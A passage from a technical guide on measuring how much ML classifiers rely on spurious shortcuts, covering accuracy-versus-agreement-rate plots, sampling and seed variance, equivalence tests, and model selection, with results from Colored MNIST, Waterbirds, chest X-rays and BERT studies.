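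If selection depends only on the label and the shortcut, the contents of each group stay the same, so reweighting works. The class proportions can still change. When Makar and colleagues removed women without pneumonia, they raised the share of positives and lowered the share of women. If collectors also favour some images within a group, for instance by keeping only the clearest pictures of cows on beaches, that group's contents change too.

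### Intensity and unseen values

Some shifts in a shortcut, such as a change in its intensity, can't be plotted on an axis of agreement rates. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of small photographs of objects and made the line brighter in the test set. The line carried no information about the label in either the training or the test set, but their network's accuracy still fell by at least 27 points.

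They also varied the intensity and the correlation of a shortcut together. Their control training set contained two copies of every image, one with an aligned shortcut and one with a conflicting shortcut. For a second set, they duplicated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Networks trained on the second set lost more accuracy when the shortcut's intensity and correlation changed in the test data. Because both sets contain the same distinct images, the difference must come from how often the aligned ones were repeated in training.

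A small example from the same paper shows why accuracy need not follow a straight line in intensity. A linear classifier receives two numbers, a core feature that always equals the label (+1 or −1) and a shortcut that equals it in a share r of the training examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and answers with the sign of the sum. Nagarajan and colleagues solve for the two weights after gradient descent on an exponential loss for a time t:

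w(shortcut) / w(core) = [ln(1 + 2rt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − r)t)] / [ln(1 + 2rt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − r)t)]

On a conflicting example the two terms pull in opposite directions. The classifier is right as long as the core term is larger, so its accuracy on conflicting examples drops from 100% to 0% once the shortcut's intensity passes w(core) / w(shortcut). For t = 1,000 the formula gives:

| Training agreement rate r | w(shortcut) / w(core) | Intensity at which conflicting examples fail |
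|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | never |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the training intensity of 1, the classifiers in the first three rows all score 100% for every q, so we can distinguish them by varying the intensity but not by varying q.

A shortcut value that never occurred in training also has no place on the axis, because it isn't associated with any label and so the example is neither aligned nor conflicting. A bachelor's thesis by Hidayat (2026), *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, compares unseen shortcut values with conflicting ones. Hidayat placed black MNIST digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds. One test set reassigned the known backgrounds to other digits, and another used new backgrounds. With four backgrounds per digit, the averaged predictions of eight networks were 42.1% accurate on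 the reassigned backgrounds and 67.6% accurate on the new ones. New backgrounds don't bias the networks towards a particular wrong digit, though their novelty may cause other errors. Hidayat therefore bases conclusions about the shortcut mainly on the reassigned backgrounds.

The two kinds of shift are easy to mix by accident. In the medium version of the dog-breed task, three quarters of the test images are conflicting examples, but the rest show corgis in snow, which appears in none of the training images. Accuracy on this test set therefore shouldn't be plotted at q = 0.

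### Varying the training data

In a training sweep, every model has its own accuracies on aligned and conflicting examples. If these are a(r) and c(r) for a model trained at rate r, its accuracy on a test set with agreement rate q is

accuracy(r) = q·a(r) + (1 − q)·c(r)

Here q is fixed and r varies, and nothing forces a(r) or c(r) to change in proportion to r.

Colored MNIST is an extreme case. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour agrees with it in a fraction r of the training data. When the two cues disagree, the best predictor for the training data follows shape if r is between 0.5 and 0.75, and colour if r is above 0.75. On a test set where colour never agrees with the label (q = 0), this predictor's accuracy stays at 75% until r reaches 0.75 and then drops to 0%.

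Pal and colleagues tested SITAR, their method for making a classifier less sensitive to shortcuts, in a training sweep. SITAR compresses each image into a short list of numbers and adds noise to them during training, with the most noise on the numbers that correlate most strongly with the label. It also penalizes the classifier for changing its output when the noise is added. The sweep used training rates of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The shortcut is uninformative at 0.5, and no training examples conflict with it at 1.

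At a training rate of 1, ERM scored 0%. The paper doesn't state the test rate for the sweep, but a score of zero suggests that the correlation was fully reversed, because a model that uses only colour should still get 10% on the paper's standard test set, where q = 0.1. In the standard setup, with r = 0.9 and q = 0.1, ERM scored about 10% and SITAR between 65% and 70%, against a ceiling of 75%. Pal and colleagues also report that SITAR loses no accuracy when the training data contain no shortcut, which a test sweep of a model trained at 0.9 couldn't have shown.

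Accuracy can fall across a training sweep even without label noise. Nagarajan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on digits whose shape fully determined the label and tested them with the shortcut reversed. Accuracy fell steadily as r rose from 0.5 to 1. They argue that fitting many digits by shape takes larger weights than fitting a few. The training method they studied tends to produce small weights, so the classifier relies on the shortcut for the aligned majority and on shape mainly for the conflicting minority. Because the number of conflicting examples matters, researchers should keep the total number of training examples constant across a training sweep.

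The training rate doesn't determine the result by itself, either. In Hidayat's training data the background always agrees with the digit, so r = 1, but a single network's accuracy on reassigned backgrounds rose from 37.5% when each digit had four backgrounds to 71.3% with eight and over 91% with 32 or more. A larger set of backgrounds is harder to memorize, which pushes the network to learn the digits.

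Where the budget allows, the most informative design is a grid of training rates by test rates. For the best possible predictor on Colored MNIST it looks like this:

| Training rate | Test q = 0.1 | Test q = 0.5 | Test q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Each row is a test sweep that follows a straight line and shows how much one model depends on colour. Each column is a training sweep with a jump between 0.7 and 0.9, and shows how strong the correlation has to be before training produces that dependence.

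Almost all of the compute goes into the rows. Four training rates with five repetitions each require twenty training runs, whereas every test column can be calculated from the accuracies in the four groups. A researcher with only enough compute for two rows should train one model at the agreement rate of the real data and one at 0.5, as Makar and colleagues did with their bird data. At 0.5, the shortcut does not help predict the label during training, so any slope in that model's accuracy is a sign that the test groups differ in difficulty.

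## Drawing the plot and its uncertainty

A fixed model's line is easy to draw because it depends only on the model's accuracy on aligned examples (a) and on conflicting ones (c). It is harder to give readers something to compare it with and to show how far off the line could be.

### What belongs on the plot

The horizontal axis should run from q = 0 to q = 1, and its label should make clear that q describes the test data. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) plots the accuracy of ERM, IRM and a reference model on a variant of Colored MNIST. The figure's horizontal axis gives the strength of the correlations in training, so it shows a training sweep, although it looks like a test sweep.

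A vertical mark at the training rate shows where on the line a test set from an ordinary random split would fall. Makar and colleagues use a dashed line for this in their bird plots. If the model was trained on several environments, the plot needs one mark for each.

The plot also needs reference lines. A model that uses only the shortcut follows the diagonal from 0% to 100%. Chance is a horizontal line at 50% if the task is binary and the classes are balanced. If the classes are unequal, the line should be at the larger class's share, which a model can reach by always giving the same answer. On the Waterbirds test set, always answering "landbird" scores 78% at every q.

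The most useful reference is a shortcut-blind model, which has the same architecture and training but no access to the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues trained one on grayscale digits, and it scored 73.0% on the reversed test set, where IRM scored 66.9%. IRM is about eight points below the theoretical ceiling of 75%. The grayscale model shows that two of those points come from imperfect digit recognition, which leaves about six that could be due to colour. The plot should show the blind model's accuracy as a full line, because any slope in that line means that the aligned and conflicting examples differ in difficulty.

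Below the plot, a table should list the accuracy and number of examples for each of the four groups, so readers can see if one end of the line is based on only a few examples.

### Sampling error along the line

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of 900 aligned examples right and 55% of 100 conflicting ones. If the examples are independent, a share p measured on n of them has variance p(1 − p)/n. The line multiplies a by q and c by 1 − q, and the variance multiplies by the squares of those weights, so the standard error at agreement rate q is

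SE(q) = √[ q²·a(1 − a)/n_a + (1 − q)²·c(1 − c)/n_c ]

where n_a and n_c are the numbers of aligned and conflicting examples. The table compares this test set with one that has the same total but equal groups.

| | Estimate | SE with 900 aligned, 100 conflicting | SE with 500 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at q = 0.9 | 91% | 0.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Accuracy at q = 0.5 | 75% | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
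| Accuracy at q = 0.1 | 59% | 4.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Slope | 40 points | 5.0 points | 2.4 points |

With the unequal groups, a 95% interval (about two standard errors each way) at q = 0.1 runs from 50% to 68%, so the classifier might be no better than chance there. Equal groups more than halve that uncertainty and lose almost no precision at q = 0.9. The best split for estimating this slope would be about 300 aligned examples and 700 conflicting ones, but it only lowers the standard error to 2.3 points, and finding it requires knowing the accuracies in advance, so equal groups are a sensible default.

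A shaded band around the line is the natural way to draw the uncertainty. Eleven dots with error bars, one at every step of 0.1, are more likely to mislead because they look like eleven separate measurements, when all of them are calculated from the same two numbers. If chance makes c five points too high, the dot at q = 0 is also five points too high, and the dot at q = 0.5 is 2.5 points too high. In the case with 100 conflicting examples, the errors at q = 0.1 and q = 0.3 have a correlation of 0.999. Fitting a regression line to the dots would give a standard error of zero for the slope, because the dots lie exactly on a line.

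Running several trained models on the same test examples creates a similar dependence. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) handles this well. It scored ten training runs on the same 2,000 test items and stresses that the pooled evaluations are not independent samples. In one condition, it found no shortcuts in 34,800 evaluations and gives no confidence bound for that result.

The formula needs adjusting in some cases:

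- **Accuracies near 0% or 100%.** If a model gets none of 100 conflicting examples right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a true accuracy of 3% would produce that result about one time in twenty. A Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, avoids this.
- **Clustered examples.** Makar and colleagues made 19,000 backgrounds from 500 photographs. A model that mistakes one pond for land will probably do so in every rotated copy, so there are fewer independent examples than images. The remedy is to resample whole photographs when estimating the error.
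- **Matched pairs.** If the experimenter paints every digit in both colours, each digit can be given a score: +1 if the model is right only on the aligned version, −1 if it is right only on the conflicting version, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the slope, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of digits.

Pairing can make the measured slope much more precise. A classifier that uses only shape gives the same answer to both versions of a digit, so every score is 0 and the measured slope is zero. With 1,000 separate digits in each group, the same classifier's slope would have a standard error of 1.9 points.

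### Variation between training runs

Sampling error is the variation in a model's measured accuracy from one set of test examples to another. It doesn't include the variation from retraining the model, which comes from random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed controls these choices. A developer deploying one finished model needs to know only the sampling error, but a researcher who claims that a training method reduces dependence on a shortcut also needs to know how much accuracy varies between training runs.

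Repeated training runs often differ very little in quality on data that resemble the training set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart in test accuracy. Jordan then split the test set in half and took the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. On the second half they were only 0.02 points better than average, so nearly all of their advantage had been luck with particular test images. Jordan found that runs do differ in quality when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

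The clearest example for a shortcut is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut in this task is to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. The shortcut fails when the first sentence is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "The doctor paid the actor", which doesn't follow.

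All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on an ordinary test, with examples like the training data. But on examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%. Average accuracy was about 96% where the shortcut gives the right answer, so the slopes ranged from roughly 40 to 90 points.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in several fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Across 50 trainings of one image network, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on the standard test set and 2.4 points on pixelated images.

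They also trained 100 BERT models to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely each model's gender associations followed the actual share of women in each profession. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with the employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy was barely related to reliance on gender (rank correlation 0.08), so choosing the most accurate model would not have helped find one that relied less on gender.

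Newer systems show the same behaviour. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model using six seeds. The word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on recordings like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The best seed on the first set was the worst on the second. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that variance between seeds grows with the size of the shift for small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input.

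More test data can't remove this variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the sampling interval for their measure of inequality between accents became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. Training on more varied data, with 960 hours of speech instead of 460, reduced the seed's effect on most measures but not all.

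Some of the spread between runs may still be noise from a small test set, and Jordan provides a way to check. For each test example, let ε be the share of runs that get it wrong. If a run's error on one example tells us nothing about its errors on the others, the variance of accuracy between runs should be

(1/n²) · Σ ε(1 − ε)

On CIFAR-10 this predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual value was 0.149. For networks that Jordan stopped early, the prediction was 0.22 and the actual value was 0.56, which suggests real differences between the runs. The same check works on conflicting examples alone. If there are 100 of them and 45% of the runs misclassify each one, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points in c. A standard deviation of 15 points would mostly reflect real differences between the runs.

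### Why every run should have its own line

Averaging the runs can hide exactly what the plot is meant to show. Suppose a training method overcorrects for the shortcut in half of its runs:

| | Aligned | Conflicting | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 85% | 65% | +20 points |
| Run 2 | 65% | 85% | −20 points |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The average line is flat even though both models depend on the shortcut. Both score 75% at q = 0.5, so even an error bar showing the spread between runs would have zero height there.

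A less extreme version of the problem arises when the runs fall into two clusters, because the average may then describe a model that training almost never produces. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two kinds of model among the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues, one that uses sentence structure with some success and one that relies on something close to a bag of words. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a mixture of successful and failing runs in networks trained to add numbers.

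With ten or so runs, the simplest solution is to draw a thin line for each run and a thicker one for the average, and to report the mean and standard deviation of the slopes. The sampling band should stay separate because all the runs share the same test examples. An unlucky set of conflicting examples can shift every line in the same direction, even if the lines agree closely.

The spread also helps in judging whether a difference between two methods could be due to chance. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of √2·σ, and 95% of the time it is smaller than 2.77σ. Ginjala and colleagues use 2.77σ as their threshold. Arjovsky and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.5 points for IRM on the reversed test set, so two IRM runs could differ by about seven points. For averages of ten runs, the threshold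 falls to about two points.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variance between runs to the sampling variance when comparing two medical imaging models. With a standard deviation of one point between runs, they find that a claim of superiority based on an observed lead of about one point is likely to be false, however large the test set is. This may be too pessimistic, because they took the one-point figure from studies with between 16 and 188 test cases, where the test-set noise that Jordan describes probably caused part of the spread between runs. They expect less variation on larger test sets, but warn that it may remain substantial within subgroups, and conflicting examples are a subgroup.

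### Claiming that a line is flat

Researchers often want to show that a model does *not* depend on a shortcut. A common mistake is to call the line flat because its slope doesn't differ significantly from zero. Almost any line would meet that standard if the test set were small enough.

An equivalence test avoids this. Before looking at the results, the researcher sets a margin, the largest slope that would be too small to matter. The test then checks whether the data rule out slopes beyond the margin in both directions. At the usual 5% level, they do if the 90% confidence interval for the slope lies entirely within the margin.

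Suppose the margin is 3 points and the measured slope is 2 points with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 4.9, so the slope does not differ significantly from zero. The 90% interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5, so the data also don't show that the slope is within 3 points of zero. The test set was too small to tell whether the slope is within the margin. If the estimate stayed at 2 points, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.6 for the 90% interval to fit within the margin, which would take six times as many examples.

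For example, *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares a network's angular error under conditions seen and unseen in training, and describes the network as flat. Over five seeds, the average change was −0.97 degrees, with a 95% interval from −2.41 to +0.47 that "straddles 0". That interval would support a claim of flatness with a margin of 3 degrees, but not 2. Reporting it at least lets readers apply their own margin.

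The margin should depend on the intended use. If a developer expects q to vary between 0.1 and 0.9 and can tolerate a loss of 2.4 points over that range, the margin should be 3 points over the full axis, because the range covers 80% of it. The margin then determines how much data to collect. A model that is 75% accurate in both groups, and so has a true slope of zero, needs about 3,600 separate examples in each group to have an 80% chance of passing the test with a 3-point margin. Using matched pairs may require far fewer.

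If the claim is about a training method, the equivalence margin has to apply to individual runs. The two runs that average to a flat line have opposite slopes. With enough runs of each kind, the mean slope would pass an equivalence test even though every run would fail it alone.

### Choosing settings without the reversed test data

Training methods have settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the weight of IRM's penalty. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, data held back for this purpose. The agreement rate in the validation set can matter more than the training method.

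On Colored MNIST, a validation set drawn from the two training environments has q = 0.85. A model that uses colour scores 85% on it and one that uses shape scores at most 75%, so selecting settings by validation accuracy discards those that made training ignore colour. If the researcher selects on data with q = 0.1 instead, the colour model scores 10% and the shape model is selected. But this selection uses the information that the correlation will reverse, which the method was supposed to work without.

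Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters. They built a test suite called DomainBed and compared nine training methods on seven datasets, with 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which took 45,900 networks in all. They selected settings in three ways: on held-out data from the training environments, on one training environment left out of training, or on data from the test environment. Accuracy on the reversed Colored MNIST test set was as follows:

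| Data used for selection | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| A left-out training environment | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| The test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

IRM's 35-point advantage appears only when models are selected on data where the colour correlation is reversed. Holding out a training environment for selection doesn't help, because colour agrees with the label in both training environments. ERM also gains 20 points when it is selected on the test environment, although nothing in ERM discourages the use of colour. Comparing IRM selected on the test environment with ERM selected in the ordinary way would therefore make IRM's advantage look like 55 points.

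Across all seven datasets, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. Most of the datasets involve changes of style or location instead of a reversed correlation, so this result doesn't show that the methods are useless against shortcuts. On Colored MNIST, ERM's 52% average with ordinary selection combines scores of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0% on the environments with q = 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. These scores don't form a test sweep, because each comes from a different model, trained on the other two environments.

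Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until it includes a rule for choosing its settings, and that researchers should clearly label any result selected on test data. They limited their own test-based selection to one evaluation per combination of settings, and kept the data for selection separate from the data for the final score. Without that separation, the best of 20 equally good settings, each with an independent error of 4.5 points, would look about eight points better than it was. Scoring the chosen setting on new examples from the same reversed distribution removes this upward bias, but not the advantage of having known about the reversal.

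Papers still differ in the data they use for validation. *PGrad* (2023) holds out 20% of each training environment for model selection and calls this the popular setup. Guo and colleagues keep the test environment out of both training and validation. Researchers who have labels for the shortcut often use a balanced validation set, as in the main experiments of *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025). That paper found much stronger signs of shortcut use when it switched to validation sets with the same correlation as the training data, even in a large network that had previously shown few. Balanced validation data therefore account for some of the reduction in shortcut use, and a fair comparison uses them for every method.

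Makar and colleagues reweight the validation examples to get a similar effect without collecting balanced data. They discard every model whose internal representation differs significantly between the two shortcut values, then keep the most accurate of the rest. The first step treats "not significant" as "no difference", so more models that depend on the shortcut pass when the validation set is small. An equivalence margin would fix that too.

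A plot caption should state the agreement rate of the validation data and the number of settings tried for each method. If the authors chose settings using validation data with the correlation reversed, the left-hand end of the line shows what the method can achieve when someone already knows how the correlation will change.

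## Reading level, slope and crossing points

A reader can take in a finished plot in three steps: the level of each line, then its slope, then the points where lines cross. For a fixed model on a balanced binary task, the level and the slope determine the whole line:

accuracy(q) = level + slope · (q − 0.5)

The level is the accuracy at q = 0.5, halfway between the accuracies on conflicting and aligned examples. The slope is the difference between those two accuracies.

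### Level

At q = 0.5 the shortcut doesn't help to predict the label, so the level measures how well the model does the task without that help. A random guesser and a pure colour reader both have a level of 50%, although the guesser's line is flat and the colour reader's is as steep as possible. Someone who looked at the slope first could mistake the random guesser for a robust model. The model's level is best compared with that of the shortcut-blind reference.

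The level also limits the slope. Accuracy must stay between 0% and 100% at both ends of the line, so the slope can't exceed twice the distance from the level to the nearer limit. A model with a level of 95% can have a slope of at most 10 points, while a level of 75% allows up to 50.

Label noise makes the limit tighter. Suppose a Colored MNIST classifier follows colour on a share s of the images and reads the shape perfectly on the rest. If the two groups of images don't otherwise differ, its slope is s and its level is 75% − s/4, so the level falls by 2.5 points for every 10-point increase in slope.

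### Slope

A slope of 40 points means that accuracy falls by four points each time q falls by 0.1. A slope adds as much accuracy above q = 0.5 as it removes below, so it is neither good nor bad in itself. If the shortcut-blind reference also slopes, subtracting its slope roughly corrects for the difference in difficulty between aligned and conflicting examples. A clearly negative slope after this subtraction means the model does better when the shortcut is wrong, perhaps because training overcorrected for the shortcut.

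### Crossing points

The numbers below describe two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned examples | 95% | 78% |
| Conflicting examples | 55% | 74% |
| Level | 75% | 76% |
| Slope | 40 points | 4 points |
| Accuracy at q = 0.9 | 91% | 77.6% |
| Accuracy at q = 0.1 | 59% | 74.4% |

The levels are almost equal, so the models differ mainly in slope. Setting the two accuracies equal gives the crossing point:

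q* = (c_B − c_A) / (slope_A − slope_B) = (74 − 55) / (40 − 4) ≈ 0.53

Model A is better above the crossing point q*, and model B is better below it. The gap between them is 36 points times the distance from q*, so choosing the worse model lowers accuracy by less than three points at q = 0.6 but by 19 points at q = 0. Two lines with different slopes always cross, but if they cross below 0 or above 1, one model is better at every possible agreement rate.

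The choice of model depends on the agreement rates the developer expects and on how much a bad outcome matters. Suppose q is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.

| What the developer wants | Value of q to read | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best average accuracy | 0.7 (the mean) | 83.0% | 76.8% |
| Accuracy that holds nine times in ten | 0.46 (the 10th percentile) | 73.4% | 75.8% |
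| The best worst case | 0.4 (the minimum) | 71.0% | 75.6% |

Because both lines slope upward, each aim requires only picking one value of q and checking whether it is above or below 0.53. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* builds the middle option into training by letting the developer set how probable it should be that good performance carries over to a new environment.

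The crossing point has a margin of error too. One way to find it is to take every q at which the gap between the models' accuracies is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. If each accuracy comes from 500 examples and the two models' errors are independent, these values run from about 0.42 to 0.62. Scoring both models on the same examples usually narrows this range, because the models tend to fail on the same examples. When the two slopes are nearly equal, the range can cover the whole axis, and the crossing point then has no practical meaning.

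### Measured lines on Colored MNIST

The best-known results are these accuracies, which Arjovsky and colleagues measured in the original 2019 experiment. The spreads are standard deviations over ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Reversed test set (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2% | 17.1 ± 0.6% |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 66.9 ± 2.5% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2% | 73.0 ± 0.4% |

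The training scores do not lie on the models' lines. For ERM, a line through the training score of 87.4% at q = 0.85 (the average q of the two training environments) and the test score of 17.1% at q = 0.1 would give 101% accuracy on aligned examples, which is impossible.

*Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* supplies the missing points by testing on new images at q = 0.9 and 0.8 as well as 0.1. Its method, meta-IRM, adapts a copy of the model to one training environment, then adjusts the original based on the copy's loss in the other. The levels and slopes in this table are calculated from the scores at 0.9 and 0.1.

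| Model | q = 0.9 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.1 | Level | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.6% | 79.7% | 16.4% | 52.5% | 90.3 |
| IRM | 71.4% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 3.6 |
| meta-IRM | 70.9% | 70.8% | 70.4% | 70.7% | 0.6 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 72.6% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.8% | −0.5 |

These points fit a line. For ERM, the scores at 0.9 and 0.1 predict 79.6% at q = 0.8, and the measured value is 79.7%. The line ends at 97.6% on aligned examples and 7.4% on conflicting ones. A classifier that used colour on 90% of the images and identified the shape perfectly on the rest would score 97.5% and 7.5%. At q = 0.85 the line is at about 84%. The training score that Arjovsky and colleagues reported is three points higher, which memorized images can explain, while IRM's training score is not above its line.

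ERM's level is barely above chance, so it can barely do the task when colour is uninformative. IRM's level is within four points of the grayscale model's. The ERM and IRM lines cross at q ≈ 0.70, so ERM is the better choice on new data from either training environment.

A slope also depends on the amount of training data. When the experimenters halved the training set to 12,500 images per environment, IRM's accuracy at q = 0.1 fell from 66.9% to 58.5%, while its accuracy at q = 0.9 rose from 71.4% to 73.2%. The slope more than tripled, to 18 points, but testing only on familiar data would have shown an improvement. IRM's penalty was close to zero with either amount of data, so it did not reveal the problem. V-REx deteriorated in the same way, but meta-IRM's slope grew only to about three points.

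### How a penalty flattens the line

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* plots accuracy and risk on Colored MNIST for several strengths of the V-REx penalty. The lines get flatter as the penalty weight β increases, even past 100, the weight that gave the lowest risk in the worse of the two training environments.

A small calculation shows why those two goals conflict. Compare a colour reader that is always 85% confident with a shape reader that is always 75% confident, using the usual logarithmic loss:

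| | Risk at q = 0.8 | Risk at q = 0.9 | Sum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reader | 0.509 | 0.336 | 0.845 | 0.0075 |
| Shape reader | 0.562 | 0.562 | 1.125 | 0 |

Even in its worse training environment, the colour reader has a lower risk than the shape reader. Minimizing the worst training risk therefore favours the colour reader. The paper's experiment confirms this, as a method that minimizes that risk scored 88.9% on the training environments and 22.3% on the reversed test set.

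V-REx adds β times the variance of the risks to their sum, so the shape reader has the lower objective only if β exceeds (1.125 − 0.845) / 0.0075, or about 37. Real networks can also use a mix of the two cues, so the line flattens gradually instead of switching at one value of β.

The developer still has to choose β, and V-REx has the same difficulty here as IRM. V-REx scored 68.7% on the reversed test set with the original experiment's settings, but the researchers warn that tuning on test data contributed to results of this kind. When they selected settings on held-out data from the training environments, V-REx averaged 52.1% over the three Colored MNIST environments, about the same as ERM.

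### Steady but poor

Makar and colleagues compared more methods in their bird experiment, using 20 simulations, each with new data splits and new combinations of birds and backgrounds. They trained networks at agreement rates of 0.5 and 0.9 and plotted AUROC across test rates. Their own method reweights the training examples and penalizes differences between the network's internal representations of images with land and water backgrounds. The alternatives included ordinary training, reweighting alone, random flips and rotations of the images, and V-REx.

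After training at a rate of 0.5, all the methods in the main plot performed well across test rates, and the penalized networks scored highest throughout. That lead disappeared with the original, harder-to-read backgrounds. After training at 0.9, the weighted penalty did best, and its advantage was largest far from the training rate. When the penalty was used without the weights in both training and validation, accuracy was fairly steady across test rates but low.

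The same pattern appears in the chest X-ray test. The shifted test set removes the correlation between sex and pneumonia instead of reversing it, so its AUROC column is comparable to a line's level, not to its left-hand end. Each AUROC is an average over five simulations.

| Method | No shift | Shift | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty (their method) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Reweighting alone | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
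| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Unweighted penalty | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| V-REx | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Penalty within each class | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The weighted penalty has the highest score under the shift and is within 0.01 of the highest without it, but ranking the six methods by their drop would put it fifth. V-REx is among the steadiest, but its score is close to the 0.5 of a random ranking. Some gaps are uncertain, because the standard errors for ordinary training exceed 0.06 and the weighted penalty's lead of 0.04 over the within-class penalty is less than two standard errors.

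The unweighted penalty does poorly because it rules out good classifiers. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men have pneumonia, so a perfect classifier would predict pneumonia nine times as often for women as for men. But a penalty that makes the representations of the two sexes identical also makes the rate of pneumonia predictions the same for both. Even if the X-rays fully determined the diagnosis, the most accurate classifier under this constraint would be right only 80% of the time on these data. It would predict pneumonia for 10% of each sex and miss most of the sick women. After reweighting, 30% of each sex has pneumonia, so a perfect classifier satisfies the penalty.

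Comparing the sexes only within each class also avoids this conflict. Makar and colleagues suspect that this version fails because training uses small batches. If 10% of the cases are positive, a batch of 16 images contains only one or two positive ones.

Meta-IRM, the flattest of the trained methods on Colored MNIST, also has a steady but poor result. Its developers added a second shortcut, a small patch in one corner of the image, and changed both agreement rates together. Meta-IRM scored 58.1% with both rates at 0.9 and 54.5% with both at 0.1, while IRM fell from 93.5% to 13.4%. Meta-IRM's scores are only a few points above chance on a task with a ceiling of 75%.

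### Recent comparisons

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) extended these comparisons to text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They trained simple classifiers on the output of DistilBERT, a small language model, without changing its weights. They used book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and created the shortcut in three ways: from the label, through a hidden common cause, or by selecting examples. Across all nine combinations of text and shortcut type, IRM scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than ERM when the shortcut reversed, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training set.

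Gains and losses of this kind can be turned into a crossing point. In the label-based and selection experiments, the training environments had agreement rates of 0.7 and 0.9, and the reversed test set had q = 0. If the validation data have the average rate of 0.8, then

q* = 0.8 · gain / (gain + loss)

For film descriptions with a label-based shortcut, the gain was 58.1 points and the loss was 2.2, so IRM is better up to q ≈ 0.77. For news articles with a selection-based shortcut, the gain was 8.0 points and the loss was 4.5, and the crossing point falls to about 0.51.

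In a harder test, Grunenwald and colleagues used names with a meaning of their own, inserting Morgan Freeman's mainly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mainly into negative ones. They then scored each test review with a matching name, a misleading name and no inserted name. The IRM results here use a penalty weight of 100.

| | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Matching name (aligned) | 87.0% | 72.6% |
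| Misleading name (conflicting) | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| No inserted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Level | 72.2% | 69.9% |
| Slope | 29.6 points | 5.5 points |

The lines cross at q ≈ 0.40, so ERM is more accurate even when the names are mildly misleading. Reviews without a name have no place on the axis, and ERM's accuracy on them is higher than its level. Compared with those reviews, a matching name raises ERM's accuracy by 11 points and a misleading one lowers it by 18, an asymmetry that the slope doesn't show. A weaker penalty of 10 gave slightly higher pooled accuracy than ERM (74.5% against 73.9%) but removed only about a fifth of the damage from misleading names. The strong penalty's small slope needs caution because opposite effects in the two classes partly cancelled.

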